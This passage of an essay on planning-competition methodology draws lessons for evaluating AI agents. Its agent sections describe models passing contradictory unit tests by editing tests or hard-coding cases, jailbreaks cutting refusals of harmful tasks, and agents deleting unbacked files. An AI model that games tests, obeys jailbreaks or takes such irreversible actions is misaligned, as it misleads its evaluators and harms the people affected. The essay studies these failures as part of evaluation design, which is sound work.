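Aidos proved 89 more problems unsolvable than blind search did, but 68 of those came from five domains, and in another five the two did equally well. The team had also tuned Aidos on several similar domains, including a pebble puzzle of its own. This is good evidence that the new methods help with certain kinds of problem, but weaker evidence that they help with unsolvable problems in general.

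The contest also attracted methods from outside planning. Reachlunch, for example, used an algorithm developed for checking computer hardware. Other entrants adapted existing planning methods with few changes. Haslum's *Adapting h++ for Proving Plan Non-Existence* describes changing just one step of a procedure designed to show that a plan must cost at least a certain amount.

Organisers could catch a false "unsolvable" if they had a plan, but they couldn't check the planners' reasoning. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) proposed that planners return a certificate with the answer. The certificate describes a set of states that includes the starting state, includes no goal state, and has no action leading out of it. In the pebble puzzle, all positions with a total weight of exactly 2 form such a set. A separate program can check these three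 properties, so organisers don't have to trust the planner. In experiments, producing the certificates added a tolerable amount of computation, and checking them was computationally demanding but feasible.

### Should testers score capability and safety on the same runs?

An agent that refuses every request never breaks a safety rule, just as a planner that always answers "unknown" never makes a false claim. A safety ranking on its own would put this useless agent first. One remedy is to record both whether the agent completed each task and whether it broke a rule. Suppose two agents produce these results:

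| Outcome of a run | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, no rule broken | 70% | 80% |
| Task completed, rule broken | 10% | 0% |
| Task not completed, no rule broken | 20% | 10% |
| Task not completed, rule broken | 0% | 10% |

Agents X and Y both complete 80% of the tasks and obey the rules in 90% of runs. If testers measured capability and safety in separate tests and reported only these totals, the agents would look identical. Measuring both in the same runs shows that X breaks a rule in one out of every eight successes, whereas Y breaks rules only when it fails. A company that wants to stop the violations would need to know this, because stricter rules might lower X's success rate but not Y's.

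This works for ordinary tasks that an agent can do either properly or improperly. If the request itself is harmful, completing it is the failure, so testers need harmless tasks for comparison. *AgentHarm*, which Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues released in 2024, contains 110 harmful tasks for agents with tools, in areas such as fraud and harassment, along with harmless counterparts. For example, a harmful task might be to find a person's address and send a threat, and its counterpart might be to find a shop's address and send an order. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, refused only about half of the harmful tasks. It refused far fewer when the request came with a jailbreak, which is text written to get around a model's refusals.

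The harmless tasks help explain a low score on the harmful ones. An agent that sends the order but not the threat has probably declined to do harm. If it sends neither, it may refuse too much or be unable to use the tools. Testers can require an agent to complete the harmless task and refuse the harmful one to pass each pair. An agent that refuses every request or obeys every request then scores zero. A capable agent that refused half of all requests at random would pass about a quarter of the pairs.

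Measuring dangerous abilities still requires separate runs designed to get the model's best performance, perhaps using a version without safeguards. If the public version refuses, the tester learns something about the safeguards but very little about the ability. Adding the two results would let strong safeguards hide a dangerous ability, which would matter if somebody stole the model or found a jailbreak.

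### Tasks that no honest agent can complete

Testers can also give agents impossible tasks. For *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini changed the unit tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. If the instructions ask for a function that adds two numbers, a changed test might expect 2 + 3 to equal 6. An agent can pass only by departing from the instructions, perhaps by editing the test or writing a special case for those two numbers. The pass rate therefore measures cheating, and testers can calculate it without reading the agent's reasoning. On one version built from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed about three-quarters of the tasks.

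A pass isn't necessarily dishonest. In real projects, the instructions are sometimes out of date and the tests are right, so an agent might reasonably follow the tests. If testers state that the instructions take priority and that the agent should stop and report any conflict, a pass is clearly a violation.

The 2016 planning contest suggests that testers should mix these tasks with the original, solvable ones. An agent that always reports a conflict would get a perfect score if every task were impossible, but it would fail all the solvable tasks. Testers should also make some of the solvable tasks hard, so they can tell whether an agent has found a real contradiction or merely given up.

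To report a conflict correctly, an agent should state what the conflict is. In the example, it could quote the instruction to add the numbers and the test whose expected result is 6. Anyone can check these quotes in seconds, and they serve the same purpose as a certificate that a planning problem has no solution.

### Where separate rankings would make agent results clearer

Differences in tools are a strong reason to rank agents separately. An agent that can search the internet may find a published solution, while one without access has to work it out. Both results are useful, but they measure different things. There is also a strong reason for separate rankings when some agents use a hundred times as many tokens as others, or when a result depends on a special set-up, such as the adapter behind GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

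The numeric track shows the risk of dividing a competition into too many tracks. If testers ranked agents separately for every combination of three levels of tool access, three budgets and two levels of human help, they would have 18 rankings, most with only a few agents. They could instead keep one table that lists these conditions for each result and let readers filter it. The International Planning Competition did something similar in its 2026 numeric tracks. Planners that could handle only the simpler problems ran on those, while the more general planners ran on everything, so readers could compare all the planners on the simpler problems without a separate contest.

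Human help is harder to record because a developer may spend weeks writing prompts for one benchmark, and the finished scaffold doesn't show how long that took. The history of the hand-tailored track suggests that asking developers for their hours would not solve the problem. Testers can follow the hierarchical track's example by giving every agent the same written advice about the tasks. Running each agent with and without the advice shows how much it helps and whether the ranking depends on it.

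## Why did a planner that ignored probability win the probabilistic track?

FF-Replan won the first probabilistic track, in 2004, even though it deleted the probabilities before it started planning and the track, as its name implies, was supposed to test planning with them.

### The 2004 track

In classical planning, an organiser can replay a planner's finished list of actions. That does not work when chance is involved, because the best next action may depend on what has just happened, and even the best strategy can fail through bad luck. Younes and colleagues, who organised the track, therefore connected each planner to a simulator. The simulator sent the current state, the planner replied with one action, and the simulator drew an outcome at random and sent the new state. A trial ended when the planner reached the goal, gave up or ran out of time. Each planner had 15 minutes for 30 trials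 of a problem, and scored zero for any trial it did not finish.

Most of the ten planners used methods for Markov decision processes, a mathematical framework in which an action leads to each possible next state with a known probability. They faced 20 problems from eight domains:

- Seven problems came from Blocksworld, with a 25% chance that the robot hand drops a block onto the table.
- Two came from a version of Blocksworld whose goal specifies colours and not particular blocks.
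- Five came from Boxworld, where a truck has a 20% chance of ending up in the wrong city.
- The other six came from five domains in which chance played a different part.

The organisers had foreseen that a planner might ignore chance and start again whenever something went wrong. They designed several domains to defeat this approach, but gave each only one or two problems.

### How FF-Replan works

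FF-Replan relies on Fast Forward (FF), the classical planner that first competed in 2000. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe the procedure:

1. Determinize the problem, so that every action has a certain outcome.
2. Give the rewritten problem to FF, which returns an ordinary plan.
3. Send the plan's actions to the simulator one at a time, as long as each new state is the expected one.
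4. After a surprise, make a new plan from the state that actually occurred.

The first step has two versions. The single-outcome version, which competed in 2004, keeps the most likely outcome of each action and deletes the rest, so in Blocksworld the hand never drops a block. The all-outcomes version, which came later, turns every possible outcome into a separate action. Picking up a block becomes two actions, one that leaves the block in the hand and one that leaves it on the table, and FF can use either in its plan. When the plan calls for either one, FF-Replan performs the one real action and checks the outcome.

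The difference matters in Zeno Travel, a domain about flying passengers between cities. Each attempt to complete boarding has a 1 in 20 chance of working, so the most likely outcome is that nothing happens. In the single-outcome version, nobody can board, so the problem has no solution. The all-outcomes version plans as if boarding will work the first time, and retries until it does. It reached the goal in all 30 trials, while the single-outcome version reached it in none.

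### Retries and dead ends

Whether this approach works depends mostly on how bad a failure is. For example, a car can take a short road with two moves, each with a 30% chance of failure, or a safe road with six moves that never fail.

| What a failure does | Short road | Safe road |
|---|---|---|
| The car stays where it is and can try again | Always arrives, after 2.9 moves on average | Always arrives, after 6 moves |
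| The car is stuck for good | Arrives 49% of the time | Always arrives, after 6 moves |

In the first row, each move takes 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 attempts on average, so two moves take about 2.9. In the second row, both moves have to work the first time, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Both versions of FF-Replan would take the short road in both cases, because the rewritten problem contains a two-move plan in which nothing goes wrong. The short road is the right choice in the first case but a bad one in the second.

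A failure can also delay a trip without ending it. If each failure adds *c* moves, the short road takes about 2.86 + 0.86*c* moves on average, since the average trip has 0.86 failures. It is still the faster road if *c* is below about 3.7.

The competition's Tireworld domain resembles the second row. Every move carries a 15% risk of a flat tyre, and a car without a spare is stuck. The shortest route has nine moves, so a planner that takes it arrives with a probability of 0.85⁹, about 23%. A longer route passes places where the car can pick up a spare, and the best strategy succeeds about 57% of the time. FF-Replan arrived in seven of its 30 trials, which is 23%. The overall runner-up, mGPT, takes probabilities into account and arrived in 16.

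### Too many easy problems, or a strong method?

Fourteen of the 20 problems came from Blocksworld and Boxworld, where a planner can recover from every failure. The hand can pick up a dropped block again, and a lost truck can drive on from wherever it is. *NMRDPP in the Probabilistic Planning Competition*, an account of a rival entry, explains that the best strategies for noisy Blocksworld were essentially the best plans for the ordinary version. Younes and colleagues concluded that FF-Replan won mainly because the problem set contained too many noisy versions of classical problems, and that adding random failures to a classical domain does not make it an interesting test of probabilistic planning.

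They also ranked the planners on only the other six problems, and FF-Replan finished near the bottom. A planner from the University of Massachusetts came first, although a bug in the simulator helped it by allowing impossible actions. The planner reached the goal in all 30 trials of the Tireworld problem in which no legal strategy can succeed more than 57% of the time.

Yoon and colleagues list how often each planner reached the goal. They ran the all-outcomes version themselves after the competition.

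| Problems | Best possible | FF-Replan, 2004 entry | FF-Replan, all outcomes | mGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 noisy classical problems (420 trials) | 100% | 360 | 420 | 150 |
| Exploding Blocksworld (30) | 49% | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Fileworld (30) | 100% | 14 | 29 | 30 |
| Tireworld (30) | 57% | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Tireworld with paid repairs (30) | 100% | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Towers of Hanoise (30) | 62% | 0 | 11 | 0 |
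| Zeno Travel (30) | 100% | 0 | 30 | 30 |

These figures partly support the organisers' diagnosis. On the last six problems, mGPT reached the goal 106 times and the 2004 version of FF-Replan 54 times. But if each of the eight domains counts equally, FF-Replan still succeeds in 49% of trials and mGPT in 44%. The large number of noisy classical problems explains the size of FF-Replan's lead better than it explains the win itself. Even with equal weights, though, three of the eight domains were noisy classical domains.

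The all-outcomes version reached the goal 112 times on the last six problems, slightly more often than mGPT. Replanning did well even on problems the organisers had chosen to show its weaknesses, partly because FF was so fast and many rival planners could not handle large problems.

However, reaching the goal was not always worth the points it took. In the Tireworld version with paid repairs, a planner that takes the shortest route and pays to repair every flat tyre loses 29 points on average. The best strategy gains almost 45, because it collects spares and gives up if it gets a flat and has no spare.

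Exploding Blocksworld shows that a test can also fail to reward the ability it requires when planners with that ability cannot finish their calculations. A block that has not yet exploded has a 30% chance of doing so when the hand puts it down, and the explosion destroys whatever is underneath. Clearing seven blocks onto the table, as one would in ordinary Blocksworld, has a 92% chance of destroying the table. A careful planner first sets the blocks off by putting them down on others that it doesn't need. This calls for reasoning about risk, yet FF-Replan was the only planner that ever reached the goal, and four of the six planners in the organisers' comparison did not attempt the problem.

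### The second attempt, in 2006

The next edition had nine domains with 15 problems each. Its organisers, Bonet and Givan (2006), list four teams in the final. FF-Replan, which Givan had helped to write, did not compete. When Yoon and colleagues ran the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan on the same problems, it had the highest success rate in five of the nine domains and the second highest in the other four. The official winner, FPG, beat it in only one domain.

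Five of the domains contained dead ends, and FF-Replan came first in three of them. Yoon and colleagues examined two cases that surprised them. Exploding Blocksworld had become much easier, partly because destroying the table no longer ended the trial at once. In many of the Tireworld problems, the choice of route hardly mattered. A domain can therefore contain dead ends that matter little in most of its instances. Yoon and colleagues suggested that organisers run a replanner while designing problems, to make sure that it fails on some of them.

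They also tested a small change to FF-Replan that made it look one step ahead. Before each real action, the program simulated every available action several times, followed FF-Replan from there, and compared the average results. This significantly improved its performance on Exploding Blocksworld.

### When does probability matter?

FF-Replan's success led some researchers to suggest that replanning might be enough for all probabilistic problems. Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, answered by defining when a problem is "probabilistically interesting", meaning that a planner loses something important if it ignores the probabilities. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* summarises their conditions informally:

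- There is more than one path from the start to the goal.
- The planner's choices affect which path it follows, so the difference is not all luck.
- There is a dead end that the planner can avoid, but not trivially. At some point it must choose between actions that could both still lead to the goal but carry different risks of ending up stuck.

Noisy Blocksworld fails the third condition because it has no dead ends. The choice between the two roads meets all three if a failure leaves the car stuck.

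Little and Thiebaux give the example of a person stranded on a roof after the ladder has fallen. The person can call for help, which is certain to come, or climb down alone with a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that considers only each action's most likely outcome rates climbing down as safe, and chooses it because it takes fewer steps than waiting for help. A planner that treats every outcome as a separate action makes the same choice, because it can pick the outcome in which the person doesn't fall.

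One kind of determinization does solve this problem. It gives each outcome a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the outcome's probability, so the plan with the lowest total penalty is the one most likely to go exactly as written. Climbing then has a penalty of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51, and calling for help has a penalty of 0. But this method considers only one course of events at a time. Suppose action A leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a dead end, while action B leads to each of two safe places 40% of the time and to a dead end 20% of the time. If the goal is certain from both safe places, B succeeds 80% of the time. The method still chooses A, because A's best path has a probability of 50% and each of B's has only 40%.

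The conditions concern the chance of reaching the goal, so they miss problems in which ignoring uncertainty only makes a plan less efficient. Fileworld, for example, has no dead ends. A planner has to put 30 files into five folders, and learns which folder a file belongs in only when it checks. The penalty is 100 points for fetching a folder and one point for putting a file in it. A planner that handles the files one by one loses 3,030 points, whereas one that prepares for the uncertainty, by checking every file first and then fetching each folder once, loses at most 530.

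### From a new language to a single finisher

In 2011, the organisers replaced the track's input language with the Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language (RDDL). According to *JaxPlan and GurobiPlan* (Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner), the old language allowed only one action at a time, and only actions could have chance effects. RDDL can also describe simultaneous actions, as well as events that no action causes, such as a change in the weather. Little and Thiebaux's conditions influenced the domains of later editions.

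The new language made FF-Replan hard to use. In a 2018 domain about a satellite that photographs the Earth, for example, the clouds can change in so many ways between two steps that it would be impractical to list every outcome as a separate action. Gimelfarb and colleagues left FF-Replan out of their comparison because it was so hard to adapt to such domains. The organisers had made the problems richer but lost the most obvious program for checking whether the new problems required reasoning about chance.

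PROST won in 2011 and 2014. It simulates many possible futures from the current state and spends more time on the actions that have gone well so far. It performs one action, observes the result and starts again, so it also replans. It uses the determinized version of the problem only for its first estimates, then corrects them with simulations that include chance.

By 2018, the organisers had raised the number of trials from 30 to 75. *An Analysis of the Probabilistic Track of the IPC 2018*, by Geißer, Speck and Keller, describes two further precautions. Planners had to declare before each trial whether it would count, so they could not select the lucky trials afterwards. A planner also earned points on an instance only if it did better than choosing actions at random and, where inaction was possible, better than doing nothing.

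This second rule made a visible difference. In a rerun with corrected programs, SOGBOFA was the only planner to complete all 75 trials on 17 of the instances, but it beat the minimum on only five of them. On the other 12, it did no better than a trivial strategy could.

The organisers also ran the 2014 version of PROST as an unranked baseline, and it outscored the official winner by 74.7 points to 68.8. The winner, PROST-DD, was based on the same program, but bugs had lowered its score. After its developers fixed them, it scored 81.6 in the rerun and the baseline scored 71.9. Without the baseline, the official results would have shown a close contest among new methods, but not that all of them had scored below the old planner.

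In 2023, the track added continuous quantities to its problems. Taitler and colleagues report that 29 entrants registered, four qualified for the final and one finished. The finisher, DiSProD, plans again after every action but, unlike FF-Replan, takes chance into account. Because no other entrant finished, its win is weak evidence of how it compares with rival methods. Gimelfarb and colleagues found that no method did significantly better than random actions in one of the domains, which simulated a recommendation system. That domain was too hard to show whether a planner could handle chance, whereas many of the 2004 problems had been too easy.

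### Baselines that lack the tested property

The same check works for AI agents. Before claiming that a test measures some ability, a tester can try it on an agent that lacks the ability but is otherwise as good as possible. If that agent does nearly as well as an otherwise equally good agent that has the ability, a high score is poor evidence of the ability.

| Claim about the test | Baseline to run |
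|---|---|
| It requires memory over a long task | The same agent, with all but the latest few steps deleted |
| It requires reacting to surprises | An agent that writes all its commands in advance and never sees the results |
| It requires understanding images | The same agent with blank images |
| It requires caution | The same agent, told to act at once and repair any damage later |

The last of these is the closest to FF-Replan. If the hasty agent scores as well as the careful one, most of the test's tasks probably let agents undo their mistakes.

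A small gap does not prove that the complete agent lacks the ability. The agent may use its memory on tasks that the baseline solves in another way, such as by rereading the files. But measuring memory will require different tasks. A small gap can also help a company choose an agent. If one without memory does the company's routine work just as well, the company may prefer it because it is cheaper.

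A large gap also needs careful interpretation, because the baseline may have failed for an unrelated reason. The 2004 version of FF-Replan failed all 30 trials of Zeno Travel, while the all-outcomes version, which also ignored the probabilities, succeeded every time. Anyone who had tried only the 2004 version would have wrongly concluded that Zeno Travel requires reasoning about probability. Similarly, an agent whose history has been deleted might fail only because it no longer knows the answer format. The tester should restore that information and run the test again before attributing the gap to memory.

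Testers should run the baseline separately on each family of tasks. In 2004, FF-Replan solved 86% of the noisy classical trials and 30% of the others, but the overall score hid this difference. A tester who sees such a split can report the two groups separately instead of discarding the easy one.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Chance also affects what a single run can show. A success rate near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points with 30 trials and about six with 75. FF-Replan's seven successes in Tireworld match the calculated 23% almost exactly, but they are also compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 41%.

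The average success rate doesn't show how successes are spread over tasks. For example, two agents both succeed in 70% of runs if agent A has a 70% chance of solving each task, while agent B always solves seven tasks out of ten and never solves the other three.

| Result over five attempts per task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 99.8% | 70% |
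| Tasks solved every time | 17% | 70% |

Researchers call the second row pass@*k* and the third pass^*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. If a task has success rate *p* and the attempts are independent, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^*k* is *p*ᵏ. Pass@*k* suits a programmer who can test five attempts and keep one that works, while pass^*k* suits a company whose agent handles the same kind of refund every day with nobody checking. Testers have to calculate either figure for each task before averaging. Applying the pass^5 formula to B's overall average would give 17%, although B solves 70% of the tasks every time.

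A tester can estimate both figures from a larger number of runs. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, an unbiased estimate of pass^*k* is the number of ways to choose *k* of the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of all the runs. With four successes in six runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 6/15, or 40%. Squaring the observed success rate gives 44%, and this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

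METR's results for GPT-5 show how much the choice of metric matters. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its pass@6 was about 67% and its pass^6 about 33%. Both numbers are accurate, but a reader who saw only the first would badly overestimate how reliable the model is.

Kouremetis's study of cheating cannot draw this distinction because it ran each model only once on each exercise under each prompt. One run per exercise is enough to compare average rates, but if a model passed an exercise under one prompt and failed it under another, the difference may be due to the wording or to chance.

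Repeated use also makes rare misconduct likely. At the 0.8% cheating rate that Gray Swan found for GPT-6.2 Astra, an agent would have about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of cheating at least once in 100 independent runs.

Repeated trials show only the variation that the tester allows. In the probabilistic track, the simulator drew new outcomes in every trial. If an agent test replays the same customer with the same replies each time, the repeats measure the model's own randomness but not how well it handles a customer who changes their mind. The tester should also keep a full record of each run. Younes and colleagues regretted that their server logged results but not every action, because they could not tell whether a poor result came from bad decisions or bad luck.

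### Which agent environments contain irreversible mistakes?

Many tests of AI agents resemble noisy Blocksworld in letting agents recover from mistakes. An agent fixing a bug in its own copy of a program can run the tests, read the errors and edit the code again. When agents attack an undefended network in an exercise, a failed attempt usually wastes only time. Such tests reward agents for acting quickly and correcting themselves, which is sensible there but can be dangerous where some actions can't be undone.

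| Environment | Possible mistake | Can the agent undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private copy of a program | A wrong edit | Yes, while its budget lasts |
| Simulated household | Picking up the wrong object | Usually, by putting it back |
| Undefended test network | A failed attack | Usually, by trying another |
| Defended network | An attack that sets off an alarm | Often not, if the defenders shut it out |
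| Customer service | Cancelling the wrong booking | Only if the seat is still available |
| Email | Sending a confidential message to a stranger | No |
| Shared file store | Deleting another team's only copy | No |

The answer depends on the details of the test, not just its subject. A file store with automatic backups has no dead end, but a coding task has one if the agent works directly on a live database. Limits also matter. Even if the car on the short road can simply retry a failed move, it arrives only 49% of the time when it is allowed two moves, and 78% of the time when it is allowed three.

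A tester who can save and restore the environment can look for dead ends. After a failed run, the tester goes back to several earlier points and lets the agent, a stronger agent or a person continue from each. If these attempts often succeed from one point but never from the next, the action in between probably ruled out success. The tester can then apply Little and Thiebaux's third condition by checking whether the agent had another reasonable option at that moment. If every route to the goal carried the same risk, the agent failed because of bad luck rather than carelessness.

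This check misses harm outside the goal, as in Gray Swan's file-store scenario, where an agent could complete its task by deleting another team's file. The tester needs an explicit rule for this, such as counting the loss of any file without a backup as a failure.

A tester can check whether an agent adjusts to the stakes by setting the same task twice, as the 2004 organisers did with Tireworld, which had one version with a repair service and one without. For example, an agent might have to clean up a database that has a tested backup, and then an identical one that has none, with files it can read stating whether a backup exists. Deleting quickly and restoring anything that turns out to matter is reasonable when there is a backup, but a careful agent would make a copy or ask first when there isn't. If the agent behaves the same way both times, it is either ignoring the risk or taking precautions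 that the first task doesn't need, and the tester can tell which from the record of its actions.

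## Does winning show that a method is better?

Much of FF-Replan's strength came from FF, a planner that other people had written. Competitions rank whole programs, and a program's score depends on its engineering, tuning and reused code as well as any new idea in it. A win therefore doesn't show which of these was responsible.

### Who deserves the credit for a portfolio?

Portfolios usually beat the individual planners they combine because different planners fail on different problems, and because most planners find a plan quickly or not at all. A portfolio that divides 30 minutes equally among four planners still gives each one seven and a half minutes, far longer than it takes to find most solutions.

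Vallati, Chrpa and McCluskey, in *What you always wanted to know about the deterministic part*, calculated how many instances the 2014 entrants could have solved in combination. They tried every group of two to four planners and counted an instance as solved if any member had solved it:

| 2014 track | Best single planner | Best two | Best four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agile | 40.7% | 59.3% | 82.9% |
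| Satisficing | 70.7% | 88.9% | 95.0% |
| Optimal | 53.9% | 60.0% | 63.9% |

These figures are upper limits, because they assume that the choice of planner is perfect for every instance and that the chosen planner gets the full time. The optimal planners gained least, perhaps because many of them used similar methods or because the instances were so hard. A portfolio won the satisficing track that year, but portfolios tended to do poorly in the other two tracks.

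In 2018, a portfolio called Delfi won the optimal track, solving 126 instances to the runner-up's 124. It turns each problem into an image, and a neural network trained on older problems picks one planner to run. In a position paper for the 2019 ICAPS workshop, Stefan Edelkamp and Ionut Moraru counted how often Delfi had chosen each method. Their counts add up to more than 126 because Delfi also ran on reformulated versions of some problems.

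| Method | Times chosen | Times successful |
|---|---|---|
| SymBA\* | 110 | 73 |
| LM-cut | 64 | 37 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 47 | 20 |
| Pattern databases | 17 | 13 |
| Blind search | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 240 | 145 |

Half of Delfi's successes came from SymBA\*, which had won the track in 2014. Edelkamp and Moraru, whose own planners had competed against Delfi, objected that a portfolio often spends more than 99.9% of its running time in existing programs. The portfolio's developers still get the prize, and then find it easier to win grants and publish in leading journals. Edelkamp and Moraru feared that people who develop new search methods would eventually stop entering.

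The table doesn't show how much SymBA\* contributed to Delfi's result, because Delfi's other planners might have solved many of the same instances. Running Delfi again without SymBA\* would show this. To measure the value of the selection step, Edelkamp and Moraru suggest comparing a portfolio of *n* planners with one that gives each planner 1/*n* of the time. The official results offer only a rough guide. A baseline that uses a two-way search like SymBA\*'s, but no heuristic, solved 118 of the 200 instances, eight fewer than Delfi.

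The 2023 satisficing track included something closer to a controlled experiment. *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023) reports that Levitron combines Scorpion Maidu with another entrant, Powerlifted. Levitron scored 1.9 points more than Scorpion Maidu in a domain about folding proteins, where Powerlifted was strong, but two points less in Slitherlink. The two planners scored almost the same in every other domain, so adding Powerlifted changed where the points came from but had little effect on the total.

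Organisers can't easily exclude portfolios because the term is hard to define. Edelkamp and Moraru tried and had the same trouble as Taitler and colleagues. If a portfolio is a planner that selects and runs existing planners, a developer can evade the definition by moving the selection step deeper into the program. If an ordinary planner is one that searches a single set of states, planners that also search simplified versions of the problem to calculate their heuristics don't count as ordinary. LAMA is a borderline case, since it runs several searches and combines techniques from different researchers. In the end, Edelkamp and Moraru asked only that organisers label portfolios as such.

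A ban on other people's code would have excluded most of the 2018 entrants, which built on the same open-source system, Fast Downward. Shared code also means separate entries are not always independent ideas. In 2023, one person had contributed to 34 of the 65 classical entries.

### Rewarding what a planner adds

The Sparkle Planning Challenge tried to assign credit by scoring each planner on what it added to a portfolio of all the entrants. Under its rules for 2019, the organisers would train a selector program on older competition problems to choose among the planners. They would divide one gold medal in proportion to the planners' contributions instead of naming a winner. For ten days before the deadline, they would rebuild the selector every day or two and publish the contributions, so that teams could improve their planners and resubmit.

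Suppose three planners are given 100 tasks and the selector always chooses correctly. Planners A and B solve the same 60 tasks, A alone solves another five, B alone solves three, and C alone solves 12.

| Planner | Tasks solved | Tasks lost without it | Share of the medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 5 | 25% |
| B | 63 | 3 | 15% |
| C | 12 | 12 | 60% |

C gets the largest share, although it solves the fewest tasks. This rewards a team for working on problems that nobody else can solve, but it gives no credit for the 60 tasks that A and B share. One alternative is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain. Here, it splits the credit for each task equally among the planners that solve it, which gives A 44% of the medal, B 41% and C 15%. Sparkle's actual measure used running times with a penalty for unsolved tasks, but the same problem arises when two planners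 perform alike.

AI models complement one another too. Snorkel AI (2026) reports a three-way tie at the top of Senior SWE-Bench, a test of software engineering. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 33 tasks, or 34.7%, to the required standard. Between them they solved 55 different tasks, only 13 of which all three solved. A selector that always picked the right model for each task would therefore have scored about 58%. Some of that gain may be luck, because one model given three attempts would probably also solve more than 33 tasks. Running each model several times would show how much the models really differ.

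### Have planners improved since 2011?

LAMA won the satisficing track in 2011. When it ran as a baseline in 2023, only three entrants in that track beat it. In the agile track, LAMA scored 40.28 points and the winner, DecStar, scored 40.25, so twelve years of research had apparently produced no faster planner.

The scores for individual domains give a better picture of progress. A third of LAMA's agile points came from Rubik's Cube. Without that domain, five entrants would have beaten LAMA, the best of them by six points. In each of the other six domains, at least one entrant scored higher than LAMA. Picking the best of 22 entrants for each domain afterwards exaggerates the newer planners' advantage. They do seem to be faster on particular kinds of problem, though none was clearly faster across all seven domains.

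Vallati and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2014 by running the 2011 winners on that year's problems:

| Track | Instances | 2011 winner | 2014 winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | 280 | LAMA, 134 solved | IBaCoP2, 198 |
| Optimal | 280 | FDSS-1, 103 | SymBA\*-2, 151 |
| Multi-core | 280 | ArvandHerd (2011 version), 136 | ArvandHerd (2014 version), 161 |
| Temporal | 200 | DAE-YAHSP (updated), 75 | YAHSP3-MT, 97 |

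LAMA would have come twelfth of 21 in the 2014 satisficing track, which makes its strong result in 2023 surprising. Tuning may explain part of the difference. Of the 23 domains used in 2014, 14 came from earlier competitions, so newer teams could practise on them, whereas all seven domains in 2023 were new. The 2014 organisers also chose instances partly by how the entrants performed. Hapori IBaCoP2, a 2023 entry named after the 2014 winner, scored 67.7 points, slightly less than LAMA. If it was close to the original IBaCoP2, most of the original's lead over LAMA depended on the 2014 problems.

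The multi-core and temporal gains are less impressive than they look. Most of ArvandHerd's improvement came from one domain, in which the old version solved nothing. Its developers attributed this to a new program for translating the input. IBaCoP2, using a single core, solved 179 of the multi-core instances, more than any multi-core planner. In the temporal track, the 2011 version of the winning planner did almost exactly as well as the 2014 version, so the winner's lead over DAE-YAHSP does not show progress since 2011.

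The evidence of progress is strongest in optimal planning. FDSS-1 would have come sixth in 2014, solving about a third fewer instances than the winner. Ragnarok won in 2023 with 77 solved instances. A baseline that used LM-cut, the method behind the fifth-placed planner of 2011, solved 34. The baseline solved nothing in Rubik's Cube, but even without that domain, Ragnarok solved almost twice as many instances.

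That progress did not reach every entrant. In 2023, a blind search solved 50 instances and beat 11 of the 22 optimal planners. It would have beaten the same 11 without the Rubik's Cube domain, so those planners' poor support for that domain's language features can't fully explain the result. In the International Planning Competition's 2008 satisficing track, the organisers' baseline had also beaten every entrant except the winner, scoring 175.7 points to LAMA's 235.6.

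### Why old planners have to run again

LAMA-2011 scored 216 points in the 2011 satisficing track and 106 when it was rerun on the 2014 problems, with 280 instances each time. The same planner scored lower because the 2014 problems were harder for it and because its new rivals found better plans, which lowered its score further. Without a rerun like this, it is impossible to tell whether a change in scores comes from the planners or the test. For the same reason, the drop from Delfi's 126 solved instances in 2018 to Ragnarok's 77 in 2023 doesn't show that optimal planning declined.

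Running new planners on old domains favours the new planners, because their developers may have tuned them on those domains. Running old planners on new domains avoids this problem but can disadvantage the old planners if the domains use newer language features. LPG, then more than ten years old, would have come thirteenth in the 2014 agile track. Vallati and colleagues found that it would have come ninth without three domains whose features some older planners did not support.

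Changes in other software can also affect results. In a paper for the same ICAPS workshop, Chris Fawcett and colleagues ran the 2014 optimal and agile planners in eight software environments, which differed in their compilers and their versions of Python and Java. The environment affected some planners much more than others, and newer software was not always better. A container that preserves the original software removes this variation. Vallati and colleagues instead ran LAMA's settings in the latest version of Fast Downward, so the old method benefited from later repairs. This is a good way to compare methods, but it doesn't reproduce the original program.

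Howe and Dahlman had already advised researchers to include older versions of planners in their experiments. They found that new versions of a planner were often faster but did not necessarily solve more problems. They also pointed out that some competitions for theorem-proving programs require the previous year's best program to compete again.

### Did the competitions help research?

Katz and colleagues credit the IPC with an "immense effect" on planners, the languages that describe problems, and tools such as parsers and validators. Researchers can now install dozens of planners with the planutils package and generate new instances for more than 50 domains. Vallati and colleagues add that planners that once competed have become parts of real applications. The competition still attracts newcomers, who made up about half of the 47 people in the 2023 classical track.

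Sharing code this widely makes planners more alike. In 2014, 29 of the 67 entries built on Fast Downward. Vallati and colleagues warn that such planners share most of their weaknesses as well as their strengths. If a fault in the common code makes a domain unsolvable, many apparently separate planners fail on it. This happened in a 2014 domain called Thoughtful, where a problem with Fast Downward's parser affected all of the top six multi-core planners.

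Critics also worry about what researchers learn from the rankings. Howe and Dahlman's most sweeping recommendation was to stop focusing on building the best general-purpose planner. They wanted researchers to state in advance what a new method should improve, then choose problems, rival planners and measurements to test that claim. The work on symmetry in Gripper is an example. If pruning helps because it ignores interchangeable objects, it should help most in domains that have many of them. Running the same planner with and without pruning tests that prediction, whereas a competition compares planners that differ in dozens of ways.

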